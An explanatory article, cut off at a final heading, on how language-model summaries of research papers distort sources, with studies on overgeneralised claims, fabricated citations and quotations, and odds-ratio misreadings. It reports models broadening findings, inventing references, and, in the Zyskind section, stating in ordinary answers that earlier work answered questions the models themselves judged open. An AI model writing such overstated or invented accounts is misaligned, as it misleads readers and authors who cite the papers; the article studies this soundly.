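# Language-model summaries of academic sources, and why authors must read what they cite

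## What makes a summary of a study accurate?

A summary is a shorter version of a text that keeps its main content. Research papers have long begun with one written by the researchers, called the abstract. In the past few years, many readers have turned to summaries by large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that write by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A student, journalist or researcher uploads a paper, or just types its title, and gets a few clear paragraphs on its findings. Some then cite the paper without opening it and repeat any mistakes in the summary under their own names.

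### What a language model does with a paper

Early summarising software mostly copied out the sentences that looked most important. An LLM writes new sentences, and any rewording can change the meaning. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) gave five models some 35,000 abstracts, averaging about 190 words and mostly from highly cited papers in biology and medicine, and asked for a summary of each in roughly one sentence. About nine in ten of the three-word sequences in the summaries appeared nowhere in the abstract. Researchers who summarised the same papers by hand reused even less of the wording, so the models stayed closer to the original than people did.

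A language model's summary draws on the text the user supplies and on what the model absorbed in training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) compares these two sources using 25 literary classics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarised each book five times from the full text and five times from the title and author alone, and the same two models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete. For most books, they favoured the summaries based on the full text. For a few, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, they favoured the summaries written from memory in some or most of the comparisons. The judges scored completeness, not accuracy. Models encounter famous novels many times in training and will know the average journal article far less well. But a user who types in a paper's title and receives a fluent summary cannot tell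 from the prose whether the model had access to the paper's text.

Even a model that looks a paper up may reach only the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) points out that paywalls and copyright keep many full texts out of reach. A model may therefore know an article only from its abstract or from a blog post about it, and the researchers' caveats can get lost. *PARNESS* (2026), which describes software for automating research, estimates that an abstract is 30 to 50 times shorter than the body of its paper. Some research software uses only abstracts by design, because the database it searches for candidate papers supplies only titles and abstracts.

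### Faithful and true

A source is the paper, book or report that a text summarises or cites. A faithful summary contains only what the source supports and keeps the limits that the source's authors put on their claims.

This definition allows paraphrase and anything a reader could infer from the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used an early version of it and distinguished two ways a summary can violate it. A program can distort material in the source, or it can add material from outside. One of their test articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. One program's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which the article doesn't support. Another gave Goldsmith the name Nigel, which appears nowhere in the article. A third correctly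 dated the election to 2016, but the article doesn't mention the year.

A summary can be accurate in two senses: it can be faithful to the study or factually correct. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. A text is unfaithful if even one of its claims lacks support in the reference text. It is factually incorrect only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is false. Adding a correct date that the study doesn't give therefore makes a summary unfaithful but not factually incorrect.

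Maynez and colleagues thought a summary could include true information that isn't in the source, provided it made the summary better. That seems reasonable for someone who only wants to understand a topic, but it doesn't work for someone who will cite the paper, because the citation sends readers there to find the claim, and they won't find it. In their 2020 test, more than 90% of the information that the programs added from outside the source was wrong. Those programs are long obsolete, but readers still can't tell the true additions from the false ones without looking elsewhere.

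A faithful summary of a bad study repeats the study's mistakes. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared LLM summaries with the original papers, using the original text as the standard without assessing whether its conclusions were justified. Judging the study itself is a separate task, and a summary is a poor basis for it.

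### What a citation is for

A citation is a reference, at a particular point in a text, to a source. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) says that citations support an author's claims, refer readers to earlier work and give credit to the people who did it. *Ten simple rules for responsible referencing* (Penders, 2018) adds that citations let readers go to the cited work and judge whether the author used it fairly.

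Baethge and Jergas also separate mistakes in the reference itself, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number, from mistakes about what the source contains. Researchers call a mistake about content a quotation error, which is a confusing name because the error can occur without a direct quotation. August, Mahieu and Brouwer (2026), in *Building better citation practices in public health research*, list shallow reading and reliance on secondary sources, including AI-generated summaries, as possible causes.

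### One invented trial, summarised six ways

In an invented trial, researchers recruit 312 adults aged 40 to 65 with mildly raised blood pressure through a group of doctors' surgeries. They pick half at random to walk for 30 minutes a day, while the other half carry on as usual. After 12 weeks, systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) has fallen by an average of 5 points among the walkers and 2 points among the rest, a small benefit of 3 points. The researchers also notice that walkers who slept longer tended to finish with lower pressure. In their discussion, they acknowledge that they took no measurements after week 12 and do not know whether the benefit lasts.

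A faithful summary could run like this:

> In a 12-week randomised trial, 312 adults aged 40 to 65 with mildly raised blood pressure either walked for half an hour a day or kept to their usual routine. Systolic pressure fell by an average of 3 points more among the walkers. Walkers who slept longer tended to have lower pressure at the end. The researchers do not know whether the benefit lasts beyond 12 weeks.

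Like all summaries, this one leaves things out, such as the doctors' surgeries and the separate averages for each group. An omission becomes a fault when it makes the remaining claims broader.

Drop the population, for example:

> In a 12-week trial, a daily half-hour walk lowered systolic blood pressure by an average of 3 points.

A 25-year-old with normal blood pressure and an 80-year-old on three drugs can both read themselves into that sentence. The trial included neither.

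Now keep the population and change the tense:

> A daily half-hour walk lowers systolic pressure by an average of 3 points in adults aged 40 to 65 with mildly raised blood pressure.

Changing "lowered" to "lowers" in a summary turns a result about the people in the trial into a claim about everyone like them, now and in the future. Peters and Chin-Yee count this as broadening the claim, though they accept the present tense where the evidence is strong enough. A single trial of 312 people usually doesn't provide such evidence.

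Both changes together can shorten the sentence to "Walking lowers blood pressure." That is a generic, a claim about a whole category with no quantity attached. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) give "statins reduce cardiovascular events" as an example and contrast it with "many statins reduce cardiovascular events", which is not a generic. A generic can refer to some, most or all members of the category, and the reader has to guess which. In their experiment, 432 people and two chatbots rated how widely research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The same conclusions scored about a third of a point lower in the past tense than as generics. The more cautious past-tense versions also scored very slightly higher on credibility.

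A different slip turns a correlation into a cause:

> Among the walkers, longer sleep lowered blood pressure.

The researchers decided at random who would walk, so the difference between the two groups is fair evidence that walking had an effect. Nobody assigned people to sleep longer, and the long sleepers may have had less stressful jobs or drunk less, either of which could explain their lower readings. Peters and Chin-Yee found a ChatGPT-4o summary that presented this kind of association as a cause. The abstract reported that, among women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. The summary switched to the present tense and stated that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk.

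Deleting the last sentence of the faithful summary removes the limitation, but every remaining sentence is still true and supported by the paper. The shortened summary would pass a test that checks whether the source supports each claim, such as the one in Valjakka and colleagues. Yet a doctor who reads it could easily suppose that the benefit is lasting. This is why the definition of a faithful summary also requires keeping the limits.

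Last, an invented number:

> Systolic pressure fell by an average of 3 points more among the walkers, cutting their risk of stroke by 9%.

The trial did not measure strokes. The model may have taken the 9% from another study in its training data, or made it up. This is probably the easiest of the five errors to catch, since anyone with the paper can search it for "9%" and find nothing.

### Kinds of citation error

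A person who relies on a flawed summary can repeat its errors when citing the study, and an LLM that also writes the reference can add more. The errors below are listed from easiest to hardest to spot, which roughly follows how much of the source a checker has to read.

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist, such as the walking trial above. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and classed 66 as entirely invented. One credited "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in virtual environments. Ansari rates entirely invented citations easy to detect because a search turns up nothing, but each paper had passed three to five expert reviewers.

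Some references point to a real work but get its author or title wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of survey papers about AI, found a feature from the journal *Nature* credited to "Jo, A.", apparently a mangled credit for its illustrator, Pawel Jońca. The audit also found 41 real works with a faulty identifier, the code that is supposed to lead to the paper online. In 30 of those cases, the code led to a different paper. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test set for reference-checking software, also counts wrong journals and years as this type of error. Such references are hard to catch because they look complete. Ansari rates a working link to the wrong paper as very hard to detect, since a reviewer who clicks it sees a real article and may stop there. Comparing the reference with the publisher's record is enough to settle whether it is correct, without reading the article.

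An invented quotation puts words in quotation marks that the source does not contain. Checking the bibliographic record won't reveal the error, because the author, title and link can all be correct. A checker has to search the full text for the phrase, which takes seconds when the text is open to everyone and may be impossible when it is behind a paywall. Language models make this error easily because they write new sentences by default, and putting quotation marks around even a good paraphrase makes it a false quotation. August and colleagues advise authors to quote only when the exact wording matters, as with a sensitive survey question, and an invented quotation does the most harm in those cases.

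Misrepresentation means citing a real work for something it does not say. An author who cited the walking trial as evidence that walking improves sleep would be misrepresenting it. Baethge and Jergas give a real example from an early study of medical journals, in which authors had claimed that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the condition. In a milder example, a work was cited for "42 patients" when it had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. To find either error, a checker must locate the right passage and read it.

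Overgeneralisation means stating a finding for more people, conditions or times than the study covered. It is a kind of misrepresentation, but it is worth treating separately because the source supports something close to the claim. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which sorts citation errors into finer categories than these, gives the example of a citing author who applies a finding about Twitter to all online social media. August and colleagues warn students that a paper on citation accuracy in foot and ankle surgery journals may not be suitable support for a claim about the health sciences as a whole.

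Checking that a reference exists often exposes a fabricated one, as Liu and colleagues note, and carefully comparing the details exposes a wrong author or title. These checks don't detect the other three errors, because they only compare names, titles and identifiers with a database. The reference to the walking trial would be the same whether or not the sentence citing it was accurate. *Adventures in Semantic Publishing*, a paper about adding more useful links to online articles, contrasts modern science with classical scholarship, where authors cited a particular section or paragraph and usually copied it out. A modern scientific reference points to the whole work, so a reader who doubts a claim has to open the source and search for the evidence.

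A checker can miss an overgeneralisation even after opening the source. Suppose the sentence being checked against the walking trial is "Walking lowers blood pressure." The subject and direction match, and the results show a fall of 3 points. The checker will find the error only by asking who walked and for how long. The error is even easier to miss if the checker reads only the abstract. When Thelwall had an LLM rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result, the discussion section had the weakest statements in six of the journals, so the caution that would expose the overstatement may come late in the paper.

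## How often do language models overstate what a study found?

Peters and Chin-Yee produced the fullest count of overgeneralisation in LLM summaries. Over about a year, they collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and compared them with the original texts. The press picked up two of their figures, that some models overgeneralised the findings in up to 73% of cases and that models were "nearly five times" as likely as people to do so. Both figures are easy to misread, and newer models have since superseded all ten.

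### What counted as a broader claim

Peters and Chin-Yee started with 200 abstracts, the 25 most recent at the end of 2023 from each of eight journals. Half came from general medical journals, such as *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and half from journals that cover many sciences, such as *Nature* and *Science*. They added 100 full-length reports of clinical studies from the medical journals. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of full articles.

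Two coders read every original and summary, looking for a generic claim (such as "parental warmth is protective"), a result in the present tense, or a recommendation to act. They classed a text as generalised if it contained even one of these. A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, separately classified 100 of them and mostly agreed. A summary counted as an overgeneralisation if it was generalised and its source wasn't.

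The changes that count under this rule vary widely in importance. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers. DeepSeek's summary kept both the population and the comparison group, but it still counted because it changed "was" to "is". Another abstract described an operation for people at risk of losing a limb, which the researchers said "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". This change matters much more, because an operation that surgeons can perform successfully doesn't necessarily help the patient.

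At least one of the published examples is debatable. The researchers had written that their results supported "the use of the Mediterranean diet" in people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach". The coders recorded a shift from describing a result to recommending an action, but the original wording was already close to a recommendation.

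New recommendations were rare, and the four older models added them to between 1 and 10 of every 200 summaries. Generics were far more common. Given a plain request to summarise the 200 abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo introduced a generic in 51 summaries, changed a result from the past to the present tense in 41, and added a recommendation in 5.

### Ten models and three prompts

Peters and Chin-Yee tested three prompts. The first simply asked for a summary. The second added the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", because an earlier study had found that it made models more accurate. The third told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries, out of 100 medical abstracts, contained at least one generalised claim. A dash means the researchers didn't try that prompt on that model.

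| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Of the original abstracts, 20 contained such a claim, so a model that did not change the scope of any claim would score 20. Peters and Chin-Yee subtract that 20 to get their range of 26 to 73% for the worst three models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3). DeepSeek's score drops from 46 to 26, and LLaMA 3.3's from 93 to 73.

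The 73% is therefore the result for one model, LLaMA 3.3, on medical abstracts, with the prompt that produced its highest score. Since 20 abstracts already contained a broad claim, the model broadened 73 of the other 80, or 91%. With a plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The number of summaries that overgeneralised rose from 34 to 50 to 65 across three GPT models, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5, which was available only as a preview at the time. It rose from 51 to 89 between the two LLaMA models. Claude did best, and the researchers report that none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude's counts also rose, from 19 to 31 to 40, and 40 is twice the number in the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5, with 41, is among the six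 models they list as broadening claims significantly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40, is not. A difference of one summary is too small to show that one of these models overgeneralises and the other doesn't.

The medical abstracts were also the only ones in which this test could detect much broadening. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 were already generalised, including 88 of the 100 from *Nature*, *Science* and the other broad journals but only 20 of the medical ones. Among the summaries of those 100 broad-journal abstracts, 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's and 88 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's were generalised, so almost all the recorded broadening by these two models was in medicine. This doesn't show that models summarise psychology or physics more faithfully. If an abstract already contains one broad claim, the coding can't register a second, so a summary could drop every remaining limit without changing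 its score.

The models also made the opposite error of narrowing what a text claimed. Across the 200 abstracts, Claude 2 narrowed 13 generalised texts and broadened 10 restricted ones. Every other model broadened texts clearly more often than it narrowed them.

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At a temperature of zero, the odds of a generalised claim were 76% lower than at 0.7, which is widely thought to be the default on ChatGPT's website. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change this setting. Repeating the same requests gave similar results overall, so the pattern didn't come from one unusual batch of answers.

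### Asking for accuracy

Across the models, the instruction to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised claim by a factor of 1.90 compared with the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The p-value was 0.020, just under the researchers' significance threshold of 0.025.

The counts in the table are more persuasive than that average. Five of the six models that received both prompts (the GPT models, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek) did worse when told to be accurate, and DeepSeek went from 46 to 87. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only Claude model given the instruction, which improved from 31 to 24. Except for that model, the counts support Peters's warning in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, an announcement of the research, that people may expect a more reliable summary if they ask for one, when the findings "suggest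 the exact opposite".

The study tested only one wording of the request, "Do not introduce any inaccuracies." That wording doesn't specify what kind of inaccuracy to avoid, and a model may not classify a present-tense generic as one. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a much more specific instruction, to report results in the past tense, but they did not test whether it works.

### "Nearly five times as likely"

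To compare models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 clinical articles that medical experts had summarised for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. They had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise the same articles, producing 600 summaries in all. The models' summaries were more likely than the experts' to contain a generalised claim (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely".

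An odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens for each time it doesn't. If people overgeneralise in 10 summaries out of 100, their odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 gives the models' odds, 0.54. Dividing odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a share, here 0.54 divided by 1.54, or 0.35. Models would then overgeneralise in about 35 summaries out of 100, three and a half times as often as people.

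The two ratios nearly agree when the event is rare, and they move apart as it becomes common:

| Human summaries with a broad claim | LLM summaries, if the odds ratio is 4.85 | Times as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4.7 |
| 10% | 35% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 55% | 86% | 1.6 |

The last row is the realistic one. Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024), in *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, had already examined 143 summaries from the same digest under slightly different coding rules and found that 79 (55%) contained at least one generalised claim. From that starting point, the odds ratio implies that about 86% of the models' summaries would contain one, with a range of 79% to 90% based on its confidence interval. "Five times as likely" is impossible at that base rate, since five times 55% is 275%.

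These conversions are approximate and probably a little high, because the researchers' statistical model estimates the odds ratio article by article, which tends to give a larger number than the overall shares would. We can check the arithmetic on the medical abstracts, since the table has the actual counts. ChatGPT-4o's summaries had an odds ratio of 9 against the original abstracts. With a base rate of 20%, that implies that 69% of the summaries contained a generalised claim, and the coders counted 65% with the plain request. Reading an odds ratio as "times more likely" can mislead. Peters and Chin-Yee describe LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a generalised claim, but 39 times 20% would be 780%. The actual figure was 89%, about four and a half times the rate in the abstracts.

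A gap of about 30 in every 100 summaries is still large, and it varied a lot between models. Compared with the human summaries, the odds of overstating a finding were about 2 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo used without the chat website, 17 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times as high for DeepSeek. With a rate of 55% for the human summaries, those odds imply rates of roughly 72%, 95% and 97% for the three models.

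Later accounts of the figure left out more of its limits. Utrecht University repeated "nearly five times as likely" without mentioning odds. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were "five times more likely to oversimplify" than human experts, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts used 600 LLM summaries, none of them from a Llama model. It also didn't include Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts, so the 4.85 describes three of the ten models.

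The result also depends on which human summaries the models were compared with. These came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, whose contributors are specialists writing for specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that university press offices and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate, and a comparison with their summaries might have produced a smaller gap. All 100 articles reported clinical studies. The result is useful to a doctor choosing between a chatbot and a professional digest, but it is a poor guide to whether a chatbot does better or worse than a newspaper.

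Peters and Chin-Yee also note that their result seems to conflict with earlier research, in which doctors preferred summaries of clinical text by specially adapted LLMs to those by human experts, judging them more complete and more correct. The two findings are compatible, because a summary can include every main result, with every number right, and still overstate the study by changing "lowered" to "lowers".

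### When is a broader claim a mistake?

That change of tense may not be an error. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a commentary on the study, Grawitch argues that Peters and Chin-Yee measured changes in wording and can't distinguish an exaggeration from an inference that most readers would accept. Abstracts are short and cautious by design. Researchers go further in their discussion sections, where they explain what a result might mean, and people who ask for a summary usually want some of that explanation. On this view, the study compares summaries with the most conservative version of each paper, so any interpretation will look like an error.

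Grawitch is right that the coding lumps together harmless and harmful changes, as the surgery and limb examples show. Grawitch's point about abstracts is weaker, because Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' article summaries with the full articles, including the discussion sections, and found that the odds of a generalised claim were 6.72 times higher in the summaries. Discussions also don't necessarily make bolder claims than abstracts. In the eight journals Thelwall studied, the discussion section usually stated the main result more weakly than the other sections did, although Thelwall measured the strength of claims and not their scope.

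Like true facts added from outside the source, a little interpretation does more harm to someone who will cite the paper than to someone who only wants to understand the topic. If the model supplied the interpretation, the citing author will credit the researchers with a conclusion they may have deliberately avoided.

Readers also differ in how broadly they interpret generics. Peters and colleagues showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, most of them psychologists or biomedical researchers. They also gave the same conclusions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. On a five-point scale, biomedical researchers rated generic conclusions about half a point narrower than laypeople did, and psychologists rated them about a third of a point narrower. ChatGPT-5 rated them a quarter of a point broader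 than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 half a point broader. Peters and colleagues had wrongly predicted that laypeople would read the conclusions most broadly.

Scientists who read "statins reduce cardiovascular events" in another scientist's paper know to take the claim as less general than it sounds, but a patient or student who reads the same sentence in a model's summary probably doesn't. This supports Grawitch's view that the seriousness of a generic depends on who reads it. It doesn't justify the generics in model summaries, though, because the people most likely to rely on a summary are the least likely to make that adjustment.

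It also complicates the advice to use the past tense, because careful wording seems to help most with readers who would have been careful anyway. Changing a conclusion from a generic to the past tense lowered the psychologists' ratings of its breadth by about half a point more than it lowered the laypeople's.

Peters and colleagues then asked both the people and the models how best to report a treatment result that was statistically significant and of medium size. Among the people, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its runs, and one of its answers gave the reason that this wording was "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to the people, choosing "This study suggests" in 56% of its runs. Fifty runs of one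 model are not independent opinions, and the researchers treat the answers as patterns in the model's output, not as beliefs. Still, the pattern matches the tendency that the earlier study found in the summaries.

### Other tests of single-paper summaries

Other tests looked at different faults, and none of them counted broadened claims in the way Peters and Chin-Yee did.

SciPak, the press team at the journal *Science*, writes short summaries of forthcoming papers for reporters. In December 2023 it began a year-long trial of ChatGPT Plus, and Eisenstadt (2025) reported in *Can ChatGPT help science writers* that the chatbot "did not meet SciPak's standards". ChatGPT wrote three summaries of each chosen paper, one each from a general request, a request for something journalists could use, and a prompt based on SciPak's own template. The writer who had already covered the paper then rated each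 summary from 1 to 5 on whether it could go in the press package and on how compelling it was.

The raters knew which summaries were ChatGPT's. Eisenstadt defended this choice in an interview with The Last Word on Nothing, *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, arguing that only someone who had read the paper would notice that a summary had left out the sample size or the fact that the study was done in mice. That is a good reason, but the drawback is that the writers were grading a possible replacement for their own work against their own version. The trial is better evidence about the kinds of mistake ChatGPT made than about how often it made them.

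Eisenstadt was most alarmed that ChatGPT treated correlation as causation, which it did more than once. A paper in *Science Advances* had found an association between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, and the association disappeared in adulthood. One of ChatGPT's suggested titles was "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt pointed out that an editor who hadn't read the paper would have had to read as far as the methods to catch the error, which would cancel any time saved.

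ChatGPT did better with review articles and commentaries. Eisenstadt suggests this is because a person had already interpreted the findings in those texts. When the team asked for one summary that combined two studies, ChatGPT covered only one of them.

Lyu and Ke also looked at much shorter summaries, of about one sentence. They compared their five models' summaries with ones that researchers had written in annotated bibliographies, where an author adds a line or two about each important reference. The models' summaries were harder to read than the researchers' on every measure. They were also harder to read than the abstracts, while the researchers' were slightly easier. By one common formula, the researchers' summaries required about 15 years of schooling and the models' between 18 and 24. Most of the models also wrote far too much. Qwen3 averaged 153 words, compared with the researchers'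 25.

Lyu and Ke did not check whether any of these summaries overstated a finding. A 25-word sentence has little room for the population, duration and comparison group, so a very short summary will often leave out a limit on the finding, whether a person or a model writes it. Lyu and Ke's result shows that staying close to the source's wording, as these models did more than the researchers, doesn't make a summary clearer, but not whether it makes a summary more faithful.

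Clinical trials allow a stricter test, because a public registry holds their results in a fixed format. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes. Each model summarised every trial separately for doctors, patients and health insurers, producing 1,800 summaries in total. The prompts instructed the models to use only the trial record and to flag missing information.

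One person scored 51 of the summaries on six measures, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The measures were accuracy of numbers, coverage of main outcomes, reporting of risks, handling of statistics, unsupported claims and selective reporting. Summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, which means at least 23 of the 51 got the lowest score on that measure. Accuracy of numbers was next lowest at 2.29, while handling of statistics (2.73) and selective reporting (2.71) were higher. The three models scored broadly similarly, though they differed most on unsupported claims and selective reporting.

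One person scored only 51 summaries and no one else checked the scores, so the study is weak evidence for ranking models. The finding about unsupported claims is harder to dismiss, because the prompt explicitly forbade outside information. That instruction wasn't enough, and neither was the request for accuracy in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

Williams also gave each model ten abstracts related to the trial as background. The share of supported sentences rose by 1.3 percentage points, as measured by a program that checks whether one text supports another. With 1,800 pairs of summaries to compare, this small change is statistically significant, but few readers would notice it.

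Error rates that look contradictory often use different units. Some are percentages of sentences and others are percentages of summaries, and press reports often don't specify which. Williams cites a study of clinical summaries in which clinicians found invented material in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. In another test, nearly half the summaries got the bottom mark for unsupported claims. If errors at the 1.47% rate fell at random, a ten-sentence summary would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one, so the difference in units explains part of the gap. The rest probably comes from differences in the material and in how strictly people judged it.

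### What is known about current models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Peters and Chin-Yee's test on the models of late 2026, so it is unknown how often a current model broadens a claim when summarizing a paper it is given. In their data, newer models did this more often than older ones, which is a reason not to assume that the problem has gone away. But ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, and two or three models from each company are too few to predict how later ones will behave.

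Grawitch used the three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper, and the same kinds of generalisation "did not reliably appear". Grawitch calls the check anecdotal, and it covered only one paper, but it is a hint that the 2025 figures may not apply to newer models.

The best evidence on current models comes from a different task, which is checking whether anyone has already studied a question. Researchers often do this before starting a project. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet, Opus and Fable from Anthropic on this task. The model searches for papers and describes what they did, so it can overstate a study by saying the study answered the question when it looked only at a related one.

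One of the questions was whether a language model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share in conversation. GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper on simulating people's privacy decisions. That paper had tested other privacy settings and used a much longer history for each person. When GPT-6 Sol was given the full text in a separate session, its output also described several key parts as different.

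Zyskind counted overstatements by grading how much of the question each cited paper covered, from 0 for unrelated work to 4 for a full answer. An answer overstated a paper if it presented the paper as missing at most one key part of the question when an independent check found several missing. The models were given 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers, none of which an earlier study had answered. They presented a cited paper as missing at most one key part 43 times, and in 34 of those cases they overstated the paper.

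Results were more mixed on larger sets of questions. Zyskind took questions that published papers had answered and changed one or two key parts of each (such as the method or setting), or moved them to a distant field. When the models called the original paper a near match, they were mostly right after one change but mostly wrong after two changes or a move to a distant field. The errors were concentrated on the original paper, which looked most relevant. Among cited papers that differed from the question in several key parts, the models called the original a near match 48% of the time and other papers 6% of the time.

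These are answers to a researcher's question, so the 34 out of 43 is not an error rate for summaries. The question gives the model something to match the paper to, which may encourage it to exaggerate the match. But the error is the kind Peters and Chin-Yee were counting, because the answer overstates what a study covered. Many people also now encounter papers this way, as one of several sources cited in answer to a question.

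The models could often spot these overstatements when they checked a paper separately. On the altered questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. On the questions from new papers, they rejected 31 of 34 wrong claims. This suggests that they could understand the papers and that the overstatements came from how they wrote their answers.

Zyskind gave 22 models the same questions and papers. The more capable models judged more accurately whether a question was still open, but they were also more likely to obscure that judgement in an ordinary answer by describing earlier work as having mostly answered the question. GPT-6 Astra showed this pattern most strongly of the six main models. When asked for a yes or no, it correctly classed 98% of the 40 new questions as unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers.

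Telling the models to give their judgement first raised the share of answers that stated plainly that a question was open, from 52% to 63%, with every model reading the same papers. When Zyskind instead assembled the answer from the model's separate judgement and its separate check of each paper, the share rose to 92%.

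## Why do language models misreport papers?

The models in Zyskind's test could usually recognise their own overstatements, so poor understanding can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have suggested several other causes but tested only some of them.

### Reading only the abstract

The simplest explanation is that the model saw only the abstract, which may sound more confident than the rest of the paper.

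Thelwall used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B to rate the strength of the claims in the abstracts, discussions and conclusions of about 14,000 articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the discussion made the weakest claims, and the strongest were sometimes in the conclusion and sometimes in the abstract. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about the same. Authors in those two fields also made the weakest claims overall, so their abstracts may have had less caution to leave out.

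This shows that one model reads many abstracts as more confident than the discussions in the same papers. Thelwall did not ask any model to summarise a paper from its abstract alone, so it is only a proposal that the extra confidence ends up in the summary.

Better evidence for that step comes from research on spin, wording that makes a treatment sound more beneficial than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts that described a cancer treatment favourably even though the trial had found no statistically significant benefit on its main measure. An earlier research team had rewritten each abstract without the spin. In one of these trials, the disease took a median of 5.4 months to progress on the new drug and 3.4 months on the comparison drug, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The original abstract concluded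 that the new drug was "at least as effective", and the rewritten one that it was "not more effective".

Yun and colleagues had 22 models read both versions and rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. In the earlier experiment, clinicians and cancer researchers had rated the treatments 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The gap was larger for all 22 models. The models then rewrote the abstracts in plain language for a reader about ten years old. Three models rated these simplified versions, and the ones based on spun abstracts scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher for benefit. The size of that gap is uncertain because the raters were also models, and models are easily swayed by spin. But the raters saw only the simplified text, so some of the spin must have survived the rewriting.

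Many of the models could recognise spin when asked to look for it. On average they classified 67% of the abstracts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% correctly. Even the models that were good at this rated treatments more favourably after reading the spun version. As in Zyskind's test, the models could detect the problem but did not use that ability in the task they were doing.

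Lack of access to the papers explains only some of the errors. Peters and Chin-Yee gave the models abstracts to summarize, and most of the models still made broader claims than the abstracts did. The models they tested on full articles also overgeneralized.

### Habits learned from scientists

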